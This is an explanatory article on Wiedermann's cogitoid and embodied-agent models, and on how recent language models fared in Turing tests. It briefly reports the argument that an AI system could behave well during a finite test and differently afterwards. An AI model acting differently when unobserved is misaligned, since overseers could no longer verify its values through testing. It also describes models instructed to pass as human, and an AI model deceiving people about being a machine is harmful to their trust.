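# Jiří Wiedermann on machines that could in principle pass the Turing test

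## The 2012 claim and what counts as passing the Turing test

In January 2012 the Czech theoretical computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that researchers already knew enough to design a machine that could, in principle, pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. He made the argument at SOFSEM, a computer science conference, in *Towards Computational Models of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (2012). According to the abstract, existing knowledge is enough to understand how artificial minds with high-level cognition work, "consciousness included". He thought the remaining task was to combine the best theories of such minds with the most advanced data-processing technology, and that this required no fundamental scientific breakthrough.

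Wiedermann worked for many years at the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague. Since 1981 he has written with Jan van Leeuwen of Utrecht University on the nature and limits of computation. Utrecht University's *Joint Papers on Computation* lists their joint work up to 2025, including papers on machine consciousness and large language models.

The abstract supports the claim with "plausible arguments" and a high-level architecture, or a plan of an agent's main parts and how they work together. It reports no program, robot or trial with judges. The agent in the plan is conscious and has "a potential to pass the Turing test", which is more cautious wording than in the rest of the abstract.

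As the words "in principle" in his paper's full title indicate, Wiedermann claimed that no barrier of principle stops a machine from passing the Turing test. He also claimed that the necessary theories are already in print. This differs from reporting that a machine has passed, which requires a record of conversations and verdicts, and from forecasting that one soon will, which requires judgments about money and engineering as well as theory. Such forecasts have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, could not distinguish expert predictions from those of non-experts or from past failures, and both groups most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The first part of Wiedermann's claim could be true even if nobody ever builds such a machine. The second part is bolder, because a theory that looks complete on paper can still prove inadequate when engineers try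 to use it.

Wiedermann had used the phrase before, in *Intelligence as Large-Scale Computational Learning Phenomenon* (1999). There he imagined replacing a person's brain with a cogitoid, his abstract learning device, which would exchange the same signals with the body as the brain did. The cogitoid would start with a newborn's reflexes and live an ordinary human life among other people. He concluded that a cogitoid educated this way could eventually pass the test. He saw speed as the main obstacle, because a mind has to keep pace with its surroundings, and he thought the computers of 1999 could probably run only the minds of simple creatures fast enough. He assumed that a cogitoid would develop a human-like mind under these conditions, and conceded that this part of his account was "somewhat speculative".

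### Computation, bodies and borrowed theories

The claim rests on computationalism, the view that thinking and other mental processes are computations. *How minds can be computational systems* treats the thesis that all cognition is computable as a working hypothesis, which cognitive science should test by finding out how much of cognition it covers. Wiedermann was less cautious in 1999, when he opened with the slogan "Cognition is computation" and added that its validity seemed harder and harder to deny.

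"Computable" has an exact meaning here. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an unlimited tape for memory and a finite table of rules. It reads one symbol on the tape at a time. The symbol and the machine's current state together pick out a rule, and the rule fixes what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. The table is its program and never changes. A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out, however slowly. (Wiedermann has argued separately that minds, as systems that evolve without a fixed program, are a form of non-uniform computation, in which the program may change with the size of the input and no single algorithm produces all the versions.)

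The other basic notion is embodiment, which means that an agent senses and acts on its surroundings through a body. Since the Turing test uses only text, the judge never observes the body, which instead helps the agent earlier, as it learns. A program that has only handled words can explain them only with other words. In the 1999 model, sensors and limbs connect the stored representations to real events and actions, and Wiedermann took this connection to be the basis of understanding.

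The SOFSEM paper followed about fourteen years of work on these ideas. Wiedermann presented the learning model in 1998 and drew out its consequences for the mind in the 1999 report. From 2003 he turned to embodied agents that learn by imitation, using a mirror net, which joins what the agent senses to what it does. In 2006 he presented HUGO, an architecture with a built-in model of the world, and in 2009 a model of a conscious embodied agent, which he expanded in 2010. Later in 2012 he wrote *On the Road to Thinking Machines* for the Computability in Europe conference. Its abstract repeats the point about needing no breakthrough almost word for word and adds that thinking machines need not copy the brain slavishly. The abstract mentions neither consciousness nor the Turing test.

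Neither abstract names the theories that Wiedermann wanted to combine, so readers have to infer them from the SOFSEM paper's reference list. The list includes Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run side by side in the brain and information becomes conscious when it reaches all of them at once. It also includes research on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Other entries cover Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything except more symbols, and IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

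Citing a work does not prove agreement with it. The list also includes the philosopher John Searle's 1980 attack on the idea that running a program amounts to understanding, and his newspaper article on why Watson did not know it had won. Mirror neurons and grounding are the cited ideas the paper is most likely to draw on, because Wiedermann's earlier papers build on both. Watson may be included only as an example of what data processing could do by 2011.

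### What the rules decide

Turing introduced his test in 1950 as an "imitation game". In the version that *Who are you?* (2026) describes, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be her. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine joined the game, and proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with this one. He did not set a numerical pass mark for the test. Many people think a machine passes if a judge, after five minutes, identifies the players correctly no more than 70% of the time, but *Who are you?* points out that this figure comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

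Philosophers sometimes use "Turing test" in a stronger sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the phrase can also refer to purely behavioural conditions that are supposedly logically sufficient for having a mind. Wiedermann's claim does not depend on this sense. He inferred that his agent would be conscious from its design, and held that such an agent could pass the test, so a machine that passed by quite different means would not affect his theory.

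Machines of a different design have now passed a three-party Turing test. Jones and Bergen first reported the experiment in 2025 and published it in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge held two text conversations on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and had to pick the person after at most five minutes. This is harder for the machine than the two-party test, in which a judge talks to a single partner and can call everyone human. Over 1,023 games, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judge and human witness. A machine passed if the judges did no better than chance at finding the human.

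Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games, more than it needed to pass. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%. The researchers had told both models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they withheld this persona and told the models little more than to convince the judge they were human, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%. LLaMa with its persona won 65% of its games when online participants were the judges, but only 45% when the judges were undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus life.

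Because the five-minute games were short, with a median of eight messages, Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes per game. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

ELIZA's low scores are good evidence that the judges were not guessing blindly, so the passes are real, but it is less clear what they show about intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets the test as increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

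Other researchers have since changed the language, the medium and the number of players. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. They set no time limit and let the model write its own role instructions. The model passed. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on style did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish for a human trait. The sample is small, though, and the data are still consistent with a true lead of 30 percentage points for right verdicts over wrong ones.

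In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models met in mixed groups where everyone was both judge and respondent, and some of the models still passed for human. However, none of the speech-to-speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed. Listeners judged the weakest to be human only 7% of the time, compared with 87% for recordings of two people talking in English.

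These experiments also bear on whether a machine needs a body to pass. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful that Jones and Bergen's judges asked, probably because the training text of language models is full of such things. In the Finnish games, judges who looked for signs of a physical presence did no better than chance, though they did so in only 14 exchanges. However, Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. A machine without a body can therefore often, but not always, talk as if it had one. In his abstract, Wiedermann claims only that his kind of agent could pass. These results do not contradict that claim, but they weaken any case that the test requires such an agent. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes an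 "embodied Turing test" that would test the body directly, by requiring a machine to match the skill of living creatures in sensing and moving.

### The bet for 2029

The SOFSEM paper cites a much stricter set of rules, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in detail in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). The rules are for deciding *Bet 1* (2002), a $20,000 wager in which the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Kurzweil bet that one would. The winner's chosen charity gets the money.

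| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Kapor–Kurzweil bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 or 15 minutes for two conversations at once | No limit; 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and paid online participants | 36 participants from a university database | Three, whom a committee selects |
| Human rivals | One per game | One per game | Three |
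| Machine's instructions | Persona from the researchers | Role prompt from the model itself | To respond in as human a way as possible |
| Threshold | Judges no better than chance | Judges no better than chance | Two of three judges fooled, plus a ranking condition |

Under the ranking condition, each judge orders the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, the computer would rank in the upper half only about half the time, ignoring ties, so even a perfect imitator could fail a trial by chance. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how to combine their results.

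Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as a pass. When a chatbot named Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, under rules other than the bet's, he found it lacking even though he stood to win the bet if a machine passed. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) adds that he expected a long period of dubious claims. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 were far more careful, but none met the terms of the bet, which remains open. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the outcome. The 525 forecasters give Kurzweil's side an 85% chance, and the question is due to resolve on 1 January 2030.

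In the 1999 report, Wiedermann objected that the Turing test checks only for human intelligence and can penalise the slightest deviation from standard human behaviour. A judge might well mistake a foreigner with poor English for a computer. But if the judge patiently taught the same person Lobachevsky geometry, in which a line has more than one parallel through a given point, the judge would eventually find out whether the pupil could work within the theory, despite the poor English. Wiedermann wanted tests of this sort, which would measure the ability to learn on a scale that starts with simple conditioning.

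## A learning program that builds concepts and habits

The cogitoid is a learning program that Wiedermann defined mathematically. It turns an endless stream of sensory input into an endless stream of actions, changing its own memory as it does so. It learns from the order of events, whether set by a trainer or by its surroundings, and is not programmed for a particular task. Wiedermann (1997), in *Towards Machines That Can Think*, built on the work of the computer scientist Les Goldschlager, who had described the brain as a surface on which patterns of activity represent concepts and excite one another. Wiedermann kept the concepts but defined them without reference to neurons or any other hardware, which made it easier to prove things about them.

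### Concepts, links and affects

In the 1997 version, a concept is a set of features. An apple might be {round, red, edible} and a ball {round, red, bouncy}. Their intersection, {round, red}, is an abstraction of both because it leaves out the features that distinguish them. Their union, {round, red, edible, bouncy}, is a concretization of both because it is more specific than either. Two concepts are similar if they share at least one feature. The cogitoid uses unions to store things that occur together. If a bell rings while food appears, the cogitoid forms the compound concept bell-and-food.

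At any moment each concept is either active or passive, and the active ones make up the cogitoid's mental state. Associations, which are one-way links between concepts, determine which concepts become active next. An excitatory link from one concept to another makes the second more likely to follow the first, and an inhibitory link makes it less likely. Every link has a weight, which starts at zero and grows with use.

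A few special concepts, called affects, represent pleasure and pain. An active concept that contains an affect takes on that affect's positive or negative quality. Excitatory links grow from positive concepts, and inhibitory links grow from negative ones. Concepts without any affect count as positive, so the cogitoid tends to repeat any sequence it meets often, unless the sequence comes with pain.

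In the 1999 report, Wiedermann described a cycle of four steps that repeats without end:

1. **Input and output.** The concepts still active from the last cycle become the cogitoid's output, which drives its behaviour. Meanwhile the senses activate new concepts, along with their abstractions, their concretizations and any similar concepts.
2. **Choice.** For each passive concept, the cogitoid adds up the weights of the excitatory links from all active concepts and subtracts the weights of the inhibitory ones. The concept with the highest total becomes active, together with its abstractions.
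3. **Strengthening.** The links from the old active concepts to the new ones grow by a small amount, as do the links between active concepts and similar ones.
4. **Deactivation.** The old concepts become passive. The new ones stay active and start the next cycle.

If two active concepts excite a third with weights of 5 and 3, for example, and another inhibits it with a weight of 2, the total is 6. A cogitoid has a finite number of possible mental states but infinitely many combinations of weights, so it can return to an earlier mental state and react differently because of what it has learned in between.

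Wiedermann simplified the cycle for the 1999 report. *The Cogitoid* (Wiedermann, 1998) had included two details that affect the example below. Unused concepts and links weaken a little in every cycle, so the cogitoid forgets. Links also grow faster when both concepts come directly from the senses.

### Pavlov's dog with numbers

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a signal that previously did not trigger the response. Dogs salivate at food, and if a bell often rings at mealtimes, they start to salivate at the bell alone. In the 1999 report, Wiedermann explained this with letters, where *a* can stand for food, *b* for salivation and *c* for the bell. He gave no numbers, so the weights here are invented.

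Suppose food has led to salivation often enough to give the link from food to salivation a weight of 8. The trainer then presents the bell and food together three times, and salivation follows each time. This raises the weight to 11 and creates the compound concept bell-and-food. Next, the trainer rings the bell alone. The bell activates bell-and-food because the two are similar, and the concept of food also becomes active because it is an abstraction of the compound. The concept of food then activates salivation, although no food is present.

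After each of these false alarms, the cogitoid senses that nothing has happened, and this "nothing" is itself a concept. The bell and "nothing" both come from the senses, so the link between them grows quickly, here by 4 each time. The link from food to salivation grows by only 1 each time the cogitoid salivates.

| Bell alone | Food → salivation | Bell → "nothing" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st time | 11 | 0 | Salivation |
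| 2nd time | 12 | 4 | Salivation |
| 3rd time | 13 | 8 | Salivation |
| 4th time | 14 | 12 | Salivation |
| 5th time | 15 | 16 | None |

On the fifth trial the response stops, which psychologists call extinction. The example counts only one link on each side, while a full cogitoid would add up several, but it shows how much extinction depends on the step sizes. If both links grew by 1, the link to "nothing" would never catch up, and the cogitoid would keep salivating at the bell.

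In 1998 Wiedermann outlined proofs that cogitoids can learn sequences, react to similar things in similar ways, and undergo Pavlovian conditioning, including extinction. He also covered operant conditioning, or learning from reward and punishment, which requires affects. For example, if a dog's owner punishes it for jumping on the sofa at home, the home setting and the pain merge into one negative concept, which develops an inhibitory link to jumping. The dog stops jumping at home but still jumps elsewhere. Once it has stopped, nothing strengthens the link, so the link fades and the jumping can return. Wiedermann thought this matched the everyday experience that good habits are easier to reinforce than bad ones are to suppress.

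Punishment can also come at the end of a sequence of actions that the cogitoid has already learned. In this case, the cogitoid drops the last action first, then the one before it, and so on towards the start.

### Clusters, habits and a self

In the 1999 report, Wiedermann wrote that mathematicians can prove theorems about the simple tasks, up to and including conditioning. He called the next part of his account speculative because it involves many overlapping concepts that all affect one another. For that part, he offered only a plausible explanation of how a large cogitoid would develop over a long and varied life.

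A cogitoid that has unlocked doors, safes and cars has many memories with a common part, and this part becomes the centre of a cluster. Activating any of these memories also activates the centre, so centres are active more often than individual memories, and the links between centres become the strongest. Some clusters form around settings, such as "in the forest", some around objects, such as a key and everything it has been used for, and some around activities, such as unlocking.

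Habits are chains of clusters. When one event follows another, the cogitoid links their abstractions as well as the events themselves. For example, unlocking a door strengthens both the link specific to that door and the general link from inserting a key to turning it. Because every door strengthens the general link, the general routine becomes stronger than any particular memory, and it also works on unfamiliar doors. Where two habits cross, other active concepts determine which one the cogitoid follows. Wiedermann concluded that a cogitoid would in practice always "know" what to do, though he admitted that its action might not be the best one.

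The concept of self is supposed to form in the same way, as the common part of everything the cogitoid does. The self stays active from one cycle to the next. This makes the last situation similar to the present one, since both include the self, so the cogitoid can have both active at once. It can then respond to the result of its last action and try to repair a mistake. Wiedermann starts his account of consciousness from this checking, which is automatic at first.

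The part common to every situation need not represent the agent. A constant background hum would also be present in every situation and end up in the same concept. Wiedermann did not explain how the cogitoid would distinguish itself from whatever else is always there.

### The thought experiment, premise by premise

The 1999 thought experiment, in which a cogitoid takes the place of a person's brain, has several premises:

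- **The connection works.** This assumes a translation between nerve signals and concepts. Wiedermann left the translation to the sensors and limbs, and wrote that in most cases nobody can describe it formally.
- **It has a baby's instincts and a human upbringing.** The people around it provide the slow, purposeful training that he thought a mind needs.
- **It is fast enough and large enough.** It has room for a huge number of concepts.
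- **A human-like mind develops under these conditions.** Wiedermann expected it to go through the stages that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in children, but he left out the details for lack of space.

The conclusion follows easily from the last premise, since a machine with a human-like mind and a human upbringing should be able to talk like a person. But this premise also needs the most support. The other premises only put the cogitoid in a child's position, and a puppy raised in a human family does not learn to talk. To accept that the cogitoid would learn to talk, a reader must already believe that its learning rules are close enough to a child's. The thought experiment illustrates this belief but gives no independent reason to hold it.

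In *Simulating the Mind*, Wiedermann (1998) listed ten problems for computer scientists who want to model the mind. The third was the "mystery of the leap" from basic cognitive abilities to some form of mental life. He thought that automatic abstraction, combined with human-like experience, would probably bridge the gap.

### The reply to Searle's Chinese room

Even if a cogitoid passed the test, it might not understand the conversation. John Searle raised this objection to all computer programs in a 1980 paper. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He could give perfect answers by following the rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer also only follows rules, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

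In the 1999 report, Wiedermann compared Searle's room to a "frozen" cogitoid, or zombie, which has completed its education but can no longer change its weights. It would cope with familiar situations but could not record new ones, so it would eventually react inappropriately. On Wiedermann's reading, Searle has the same problem because he cannot store what he learns during the conversation.

Wiedermann also doubted that anyone could write the rulebook directly. Programmers would have to write a learning program, educate it like a child, and then give Searle the program and everything it had learned. Searle would have to keep updating this data as he talked. The data would have to cover a whole mind, because a cogitoid has no separate module for language.

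Wiedermann agreed that Searle still would not understand Chinese in such a room, unless the programmers added English labels to the instructions and data. Otherwise, Searle would understand it only if he went through the whole education alongside the program, experiencing all its sensations and movements in his own body. He would then know both Chinese and how the room understands it.

This reply is more convincing about what a good rulebook would need than about understanding. A fixed list of answers would fail in a long conversation. However, Searle's argument applies to any program, including one that learns, because he could update the data by following rules, still without understanding Chinese. In the version where he does learn Chinese, his own brain does the learning, and Searle never denied that brains can understand. Wiedermann's better point is that a cogitoid's concepts come from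 real events and actions, so the whole system might understand even if the person inside does not. Searle had already rejected this in 1980, arguing that signals from a camera would just be more symbols to the person in the room, and that the person could memorise the whole rulebook and still not understand Chinese. He and Wiedermann disagree about whether a system can understand when no person inside it does, and the cogitoid's learning rules do not settle that.

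The zombie comparison is also a weaker argument about conversation now. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test even though its weights did not change during the games. It kept track of new information by processing the earlier messages again before each reply.

### From conditioning to conversation

The best reason to connect the simple tasks with conversation is that the cogitoid has only one mechanism. If the same rules produce both sequences and abstractions, more experience might produce longer sequences and higher abstractions, and Wiedermann treated speaking as one more habit. The rules can support complicated behaviour. In 1998 he argued that a trainer could teach a cogitoid equipped with a tape to imitate any Turing machine, at least until it forgot the rules it rarely used. But the trainer would have to present every rule as a stimulus and a response, and nobody has a list of such rules for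 conversation.

His theorems also assume orderly conditions. The main concepts in the conditioning proofs have no features in common, and the response starts with one strong link from a single stimulus. For extinction, he had to assume that this link stays ahead "for some time" and then loses. In conversation, nearly every concept overlaps with others, and a remark can have many suitable replies, so the proofs do not cover the conditions that matter most for the Turing test. Late feedback is also a problem because correction works backwards one action at a time. A speaker who learned only at the end of a conversation that an early remark had gone wrong would need many similar conversations to fix it.

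Even sea slugs can learn by Pavlovian conditioning. In *HUGO*, Wiedermann (2006) described conditioning and learning from reward as the minimal test for a system intended to show non-trivial behaviour. A machine that failed this test would be a poor candidate for conversation, but passing it would not be enough.

The cogitoids that researchers built were very simple. *The Cogitoid* (Wiedermann and Beran 2003) describes a simulated bacterium that learned to move along a line towards food. In a harder experiment, a blind agent was given vision and learned to use it to avoid collisions. Both results needed help that the original definition did not include. The researchers had to tune the affects carefully, and they found it useful to give the body simple built-in reflexes, which the cogitoid observed before it took control. They supported their claims about higher mental functions with reasoning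 and experiments rather than theorems.

Size is a further obstacle. In the 1997 version, every subset of the input's features counts as an abstraction and becomes active. An input with 30 features has 2³⁰ subsets, more than a billion, so a cogitoid that followed the definition literally would soon have more abstractions than it could process. By 2006 Wiedermann acknowledged that cogitoids were computationally demanding and very sensitive to their settings, including the step sizes and the weights of affects. He had also concluded that a cogitoid could reach its full potential only when combined with a mirror net.

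## An embodied agent that imitates, speaks and thinks

A cogitoid on its own has no special means of connecting a movement it sees with one it can make, but a mirror net provides this connection. In *An Architecture of an Embodied Cognitive Agent* (2008), Wiedermann combined the two and argued that the resulting agent could learn to imitate, speak and think, and could eventually become conscious. He wrote the paper like the first stage of a large software project, listing the agent's parts, their tasks and the data that pass between them, and giving reasons to expect the whole to work. He did not report building the agent or running any experiments. In the 2006 HUGO report, which sets out nearly the same design, he had written that the ideas still needed experimental validation.

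### Four parts and two models of the world

The agent consists of sensorimotor units, a mirror net, a control unit and a body. The sensorimotor units are its sensors and limbs. The control unit, which can be a cogitoid, chooses each action. The body carries and protects the other parts. The table shows what passes between the parts when the agent waves its hand.

| Data | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
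| Motor commands | Control unit | Sensorimotor units and mirror net | Raise the arm and swing it |
| Data about the surroundings | Sensorimotor units | Mirror net | The sight of a moving hand |
| Data about the agent's own body | Sensorimotor units | Mirror net | The feeling of a swinging arm |
| Complete units | Mirror net | Control unit | Command, sight and feeling together |

Each motor command goes simultaneously to the limbs, which carry it out, and to the mirror net, which joins it with the sensations that accompany it. Commands can also turn a sensor or change its settings, so the agent influences what it will sense next.

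Wiedermann regarded the mirror net and the control unit as two internal models of the world. The mirror net is a static model of which sights, feelings and movements belong together. The control unit holds a dynamic model of how things relate and which actions make sense in a given situation. He compared the first to syntax and the second to semantics. Owen Holland and Rod Goodman had earlier proposed separate models of the agent and its environment, but a single unit in Wiedermann's mirror net can contain elements of both. He claimed that his two models together solve the symbol grounding problem, because even an abstract word leads back through other concepts to real sensations and movements.

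### Recalling the whole from a part

The mirror net learns by storing frequent combinations as units and strengthening a unit each time it is recognised. It identifies new input by finding the most similar stored unit. When the agent senses only part of a unit, the net recalls the whole unit from that part, so the control unit always receives a complete one.

This works only if the number of important units is finite and any significant part of a unit identifies that unit and no other. To keep the number finite, Wiedermann suggested limiting motor commands to a fixed set of values and reducing sensory data to a few key features. If the sight of a raised hand belongs both to waving and to reaching for a shelf, the net cannot determine from that sight alone which unit to recall.

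Wiedermann's account of thinking rests on the assumption that if a unit contains a motor command, the command alone determines everything else in the unit. This is doubtful for actions whose results depend on the surroundings, since the same command can close a hand around a cup or around empty air. But Wiedermann's agent thinks mainly by talking to itself, and the assumption is more plausible for speech, because the same mouth movements nearly always produce the same sound.

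### From a wave to silent speech

Suppose an agent has waved many times and now sees another agent wave. The sight matches part of a stored unit, and the mirror net recalls the rest, including the observer's own command for waving. The net also adds a flag marking the experience as not the observer's own.

The control unit can then predict what the other agent will do by following the links from its active concepts. If a wave usually comes before a friendly approach, the observer expects the other agent to come closer. The recalled unit can also include affects, so the observer can reconstruct how the other agent feels, which Wiedermann called empathy. To imitate the wave, the observer also needs to remember short sequences of its own recent mental states, which it can then repeat as actions.

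This explains how an agent could copy new combinations of familiar movements, but not how it could learn a movement it has never made, because the mirror net would have no unit to recall. Even a familiar movement, such as a wave, looks different to the agent making it than to someone standing opposite. Wiedermann thought that agents could fill gaps in their model of themselves by watching others, but he did not explain how the net would match the two views in the first place.

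Gestures come next. An agent makes only the most typical part of a movement, which is enough for observers to recall the whole unit. In *Chtěli byste být mozkem v baňce* ("Would you like to be a brain in a flask"), an undated paper in Czech, Wiedermann gave the example of a single gesture used to tell another agent to advance carefully in the direction shown. Agents that can make sounds add a sound to the gesture, and later the sound alone is enough. An agent links the new word with both its sound and the movements that produce it, so it can say the word silently.

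In this model, thinking is communication with oneself. The designer makes a small change so that speech commands can go only to the mirror net, bypassing the speech organs. When the agent silently says "wave", the net recalls how the word sounds and feels when spoken aloud, and passes the command and these sensations together to the control unit. The word activates the concept of waving and related concepts, such as a friend leaving. These lead to the next silent word, and the process repeats. While thinking, the agent shuts off its senses and limbs.

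Wiedermann concluded that his model supports the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, which he took to mean that language comes before thinking and shapes it. But the Czech paper describes a robot that tries out actions in its internal model before it has any language. The paper calls this imagination, so language comes before thinking only if "thinking" excludes such trials.

### The criterion of consciousness

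Wiedermann argued that an agent that can shut itself off from the world in this way distinguishes thought from reality. In the HUGO report, he traced the idea that making this distinction is the hallmark of consciousness to Alfred Smee, a 19th-century English physician. However, the mirror net delivers the same kind of unit whether the agent is thinking or acting, so the control unit would also need a signal indicating which the agent is doing.

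Wiedermann's own criterion is more demanding. He called agents conscious once their language is rich enough for them to make up stories on a given theme. More precisely, they must be able to:

- speak about, think about and explain their past, present and future experiences, feelings and intentions, as well as what they observe, in both the first and the third person;
- imitate what other agents do, describe it in words, and carry out an activity from a verbal description;
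- add new words to their language or learn a new language.

Consciousness in this sense comes in degrees, and human consciousness need not be the highest. Wiedermann imagined, for example, a mind with perfect recall of everything it had seen, heard or felt. The agents need not be built the same way, but they must also interact in a language whose words mean roughly the same to all of them.

An observer can check for all of these abilities. In *Towards Conscious Humanoid Robots*, an earlier version of the 2008 paper, Wiedermann asked how anyone would know that such an agent understands its actions and its world, and answered, "we simply ask it". The HUGO report describes a good answer. An agent that understands the word "key" can tell many short stories about keys, based on the situations in which it has met them and what it has done with them. The criterion does not address whether the agent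 feels anything while telling these stories, which is what many philosophers mean by consciousness.

Wiedermann also proposed judging a system's mental potential by inspecting its architecture instead of testing it. He compared this to computing, where any properly designed computer can in principle run any program but does nothing useful until programmed. An agent with the right architecture could become conscious, but whether it did would depend on its body, memory, speed and education. Inspection could therefore reveal only potential, and someone would still have to test whether a particular agent had become conscious. The comparison also overstates the case for the agent, because mathematicians can prove that a computer design is universal, whereas Wiedermann had only plausible arguments that his architecture could support consciousness.

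Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) later gave another reason for caution about both methods. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Pathway to Our Future*, they wrote that no general procedure can decide, except in trivial cases, whether an AI system will always respect a given set of human values. Testing fails because a system could behave well during a finite test and differently afterwards. Examining the system's description fails because of a result in computability theory that goes back to Turing. Someone might still prove a particular system safe. The result concerns safety, not consciousness, but it shows that a complete description of a system does not always reveal how it will behave.

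### Grammar and mirror neurons

The step from gestures to language is the least developed part of the design. A gesture can stand for waving or pointing, but it is hard to find one for "unless" or "yesterday". Wiedermann answered that abstract concepts gradually separate from bodily ones but remain linked to them. On grammar, the Czech paper says only that habits determine a language's syntax.

Habits can explain common phrases, and perhaps also general sentence patterns. But speakers constantly produce sentences they have never heard. In "The children who waved at the dog ran away", the children ran, although "the dog" comes right before "ran". The control unit would have to keep the children active through the middle of the sentence and then connect them with the right verb. Wiedermann did not explain how it would do this, so his argument does not cover the open-ended conversation that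 a Turing test requires.

The biological support for the mirror net has also weakened. Researchers first found mirror neurons in macaque monkeys in 1992, and some proposed that people understand an action by activating their own motor representation of it. Wiedermann relied on this research and advertised his model as agreeing well with the evidence. Hickok, in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, argued that no monkey data directly test the proposal and that the human evidence is strongly against it. In an interview with the World Science Festival (2014), he pointed out that people with cerebral palsy can have severe difficulty speaking and still understand words as well as anyone.

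Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reached the more moderate conclusion that brain areas with mirror neurons help to distinguish simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but do not help to infer the person's intention. One reason to expect this is that the same movement can serve several intentions, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the one-to-many problem. For example, someone may wave to greet a friend or to call for help. According to the encyclopedia, however, recent studies suggest that small differences in a movement carry information about the intention behind it.

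*Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions* states in its full title that mirror neurons in one area of the macaque brain mostly encode observed and executed actions differently. That raises a problem for Wiedermann's mirror net, which uses one stored unit for both. But *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons may get their properties through learned associations and still contribute to understanding. That would fit Wiedermann's mirror net, which also learns by association.

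Wiedermann had a good reply to such objections in the HUGO report. He wrote that his theory was inspired by biology but did not follow it in every respect, and that technology usually moves away from its natural model as engineers learn more. An artificial net can use the same unit for seeing an action and performing it, even if monkey brains do not. This defends the design but leaves less evidence for it. If brains do not understand others in this way, they are not an example of the mechanism leading to language and thought, and Wiedermann would need a working agent to show that it can.

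### Passing without a body, understanding without a body

In 2008 Wiedermann wrote that an agent without a body could not understand its own communication. He gave his fullest argument in the Czech paper, which responds to the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. Ramachandran had asked acquaintances whether they would rather live as they were or as a brain in a vat, with electrodes supplying the same thoughts and feelings, and he considered it irrational to insist on ordinary life. Wiedermann doubted that anyone could fool a brain in this way.

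Wiedermann imagined a computer with a camera and wheels that has to drive around obstacles to reach a flag. Nobody can prepare its input in advance, because what the camera records next depends on where the computer points it and drives. Without a camera and wheels, the computer would need a simulator that could respond to every possible move, with the whole accessible world filmed from every angle. For a brilliant scientist in a vat, the simulator would also have to supply the results of instruments not yet invented. Wiedermann concluded that a mind actively chooses and creates the data it processes, and that it needs a body to do this.

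The argument makes a good case for interaction but a weaker one for a physical body. A simulator doesn't have to store every view, since a video game calculates each scene as the player moves. The scientist in the vat could discover the laws of the simulated world, although these might differ from the laws of ours. A virtual body might therefore be enough. Huyck and Mitchell (2018) built agents with virtual bodies from simulated neurons and described them in *CABots and Other Neural Agents*. One agent controlled a virtual wheeled robot on a flat surface and obeyed five typed commands, such as "turn left" and "move to the box". Huyck and Mitchell argued that a human-like embodied agent was the best route to passing the Turing test, but thought it unlikely that any machine would pass within a decade.

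Wiedermann did not think that the ordinary test required a body. In the Czech paper he observed that the machine in a Turing test is passive and only answers the judge's questions, so classical data processing is enough. This would change if the machine could ask the judge to try an experiment and report the result, in which case the judge would be acting as the machine's body.

The cognitive scientist Robert French held almost the opposite combination of views. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) argued that a machine without a human body would fail a test with unrestricted questions, but might still come to understand the world. He asked readers to put their palms together, fold down their middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and then try to separate each other pair of fingers. The ring fingers cannot be separated. Anyone with hands can discover this in seconds, but a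 machine without them has to find it in a text. French thought judges could invent countless similar questions. He considered such questions irrelevant to intelligence and recommended abandoning the test.

The language models that have since passed versions of the test had no bodies, which fits Wiedermann's remark about passive machines. Their success does not fully answer French's objection, because most judges in those experiments made small talk rather than asking about obscure facts about the body. His finger question is no longer a fair test, since his article may be in a model's training data, and a better one would use bodily facts that nobody has written down.

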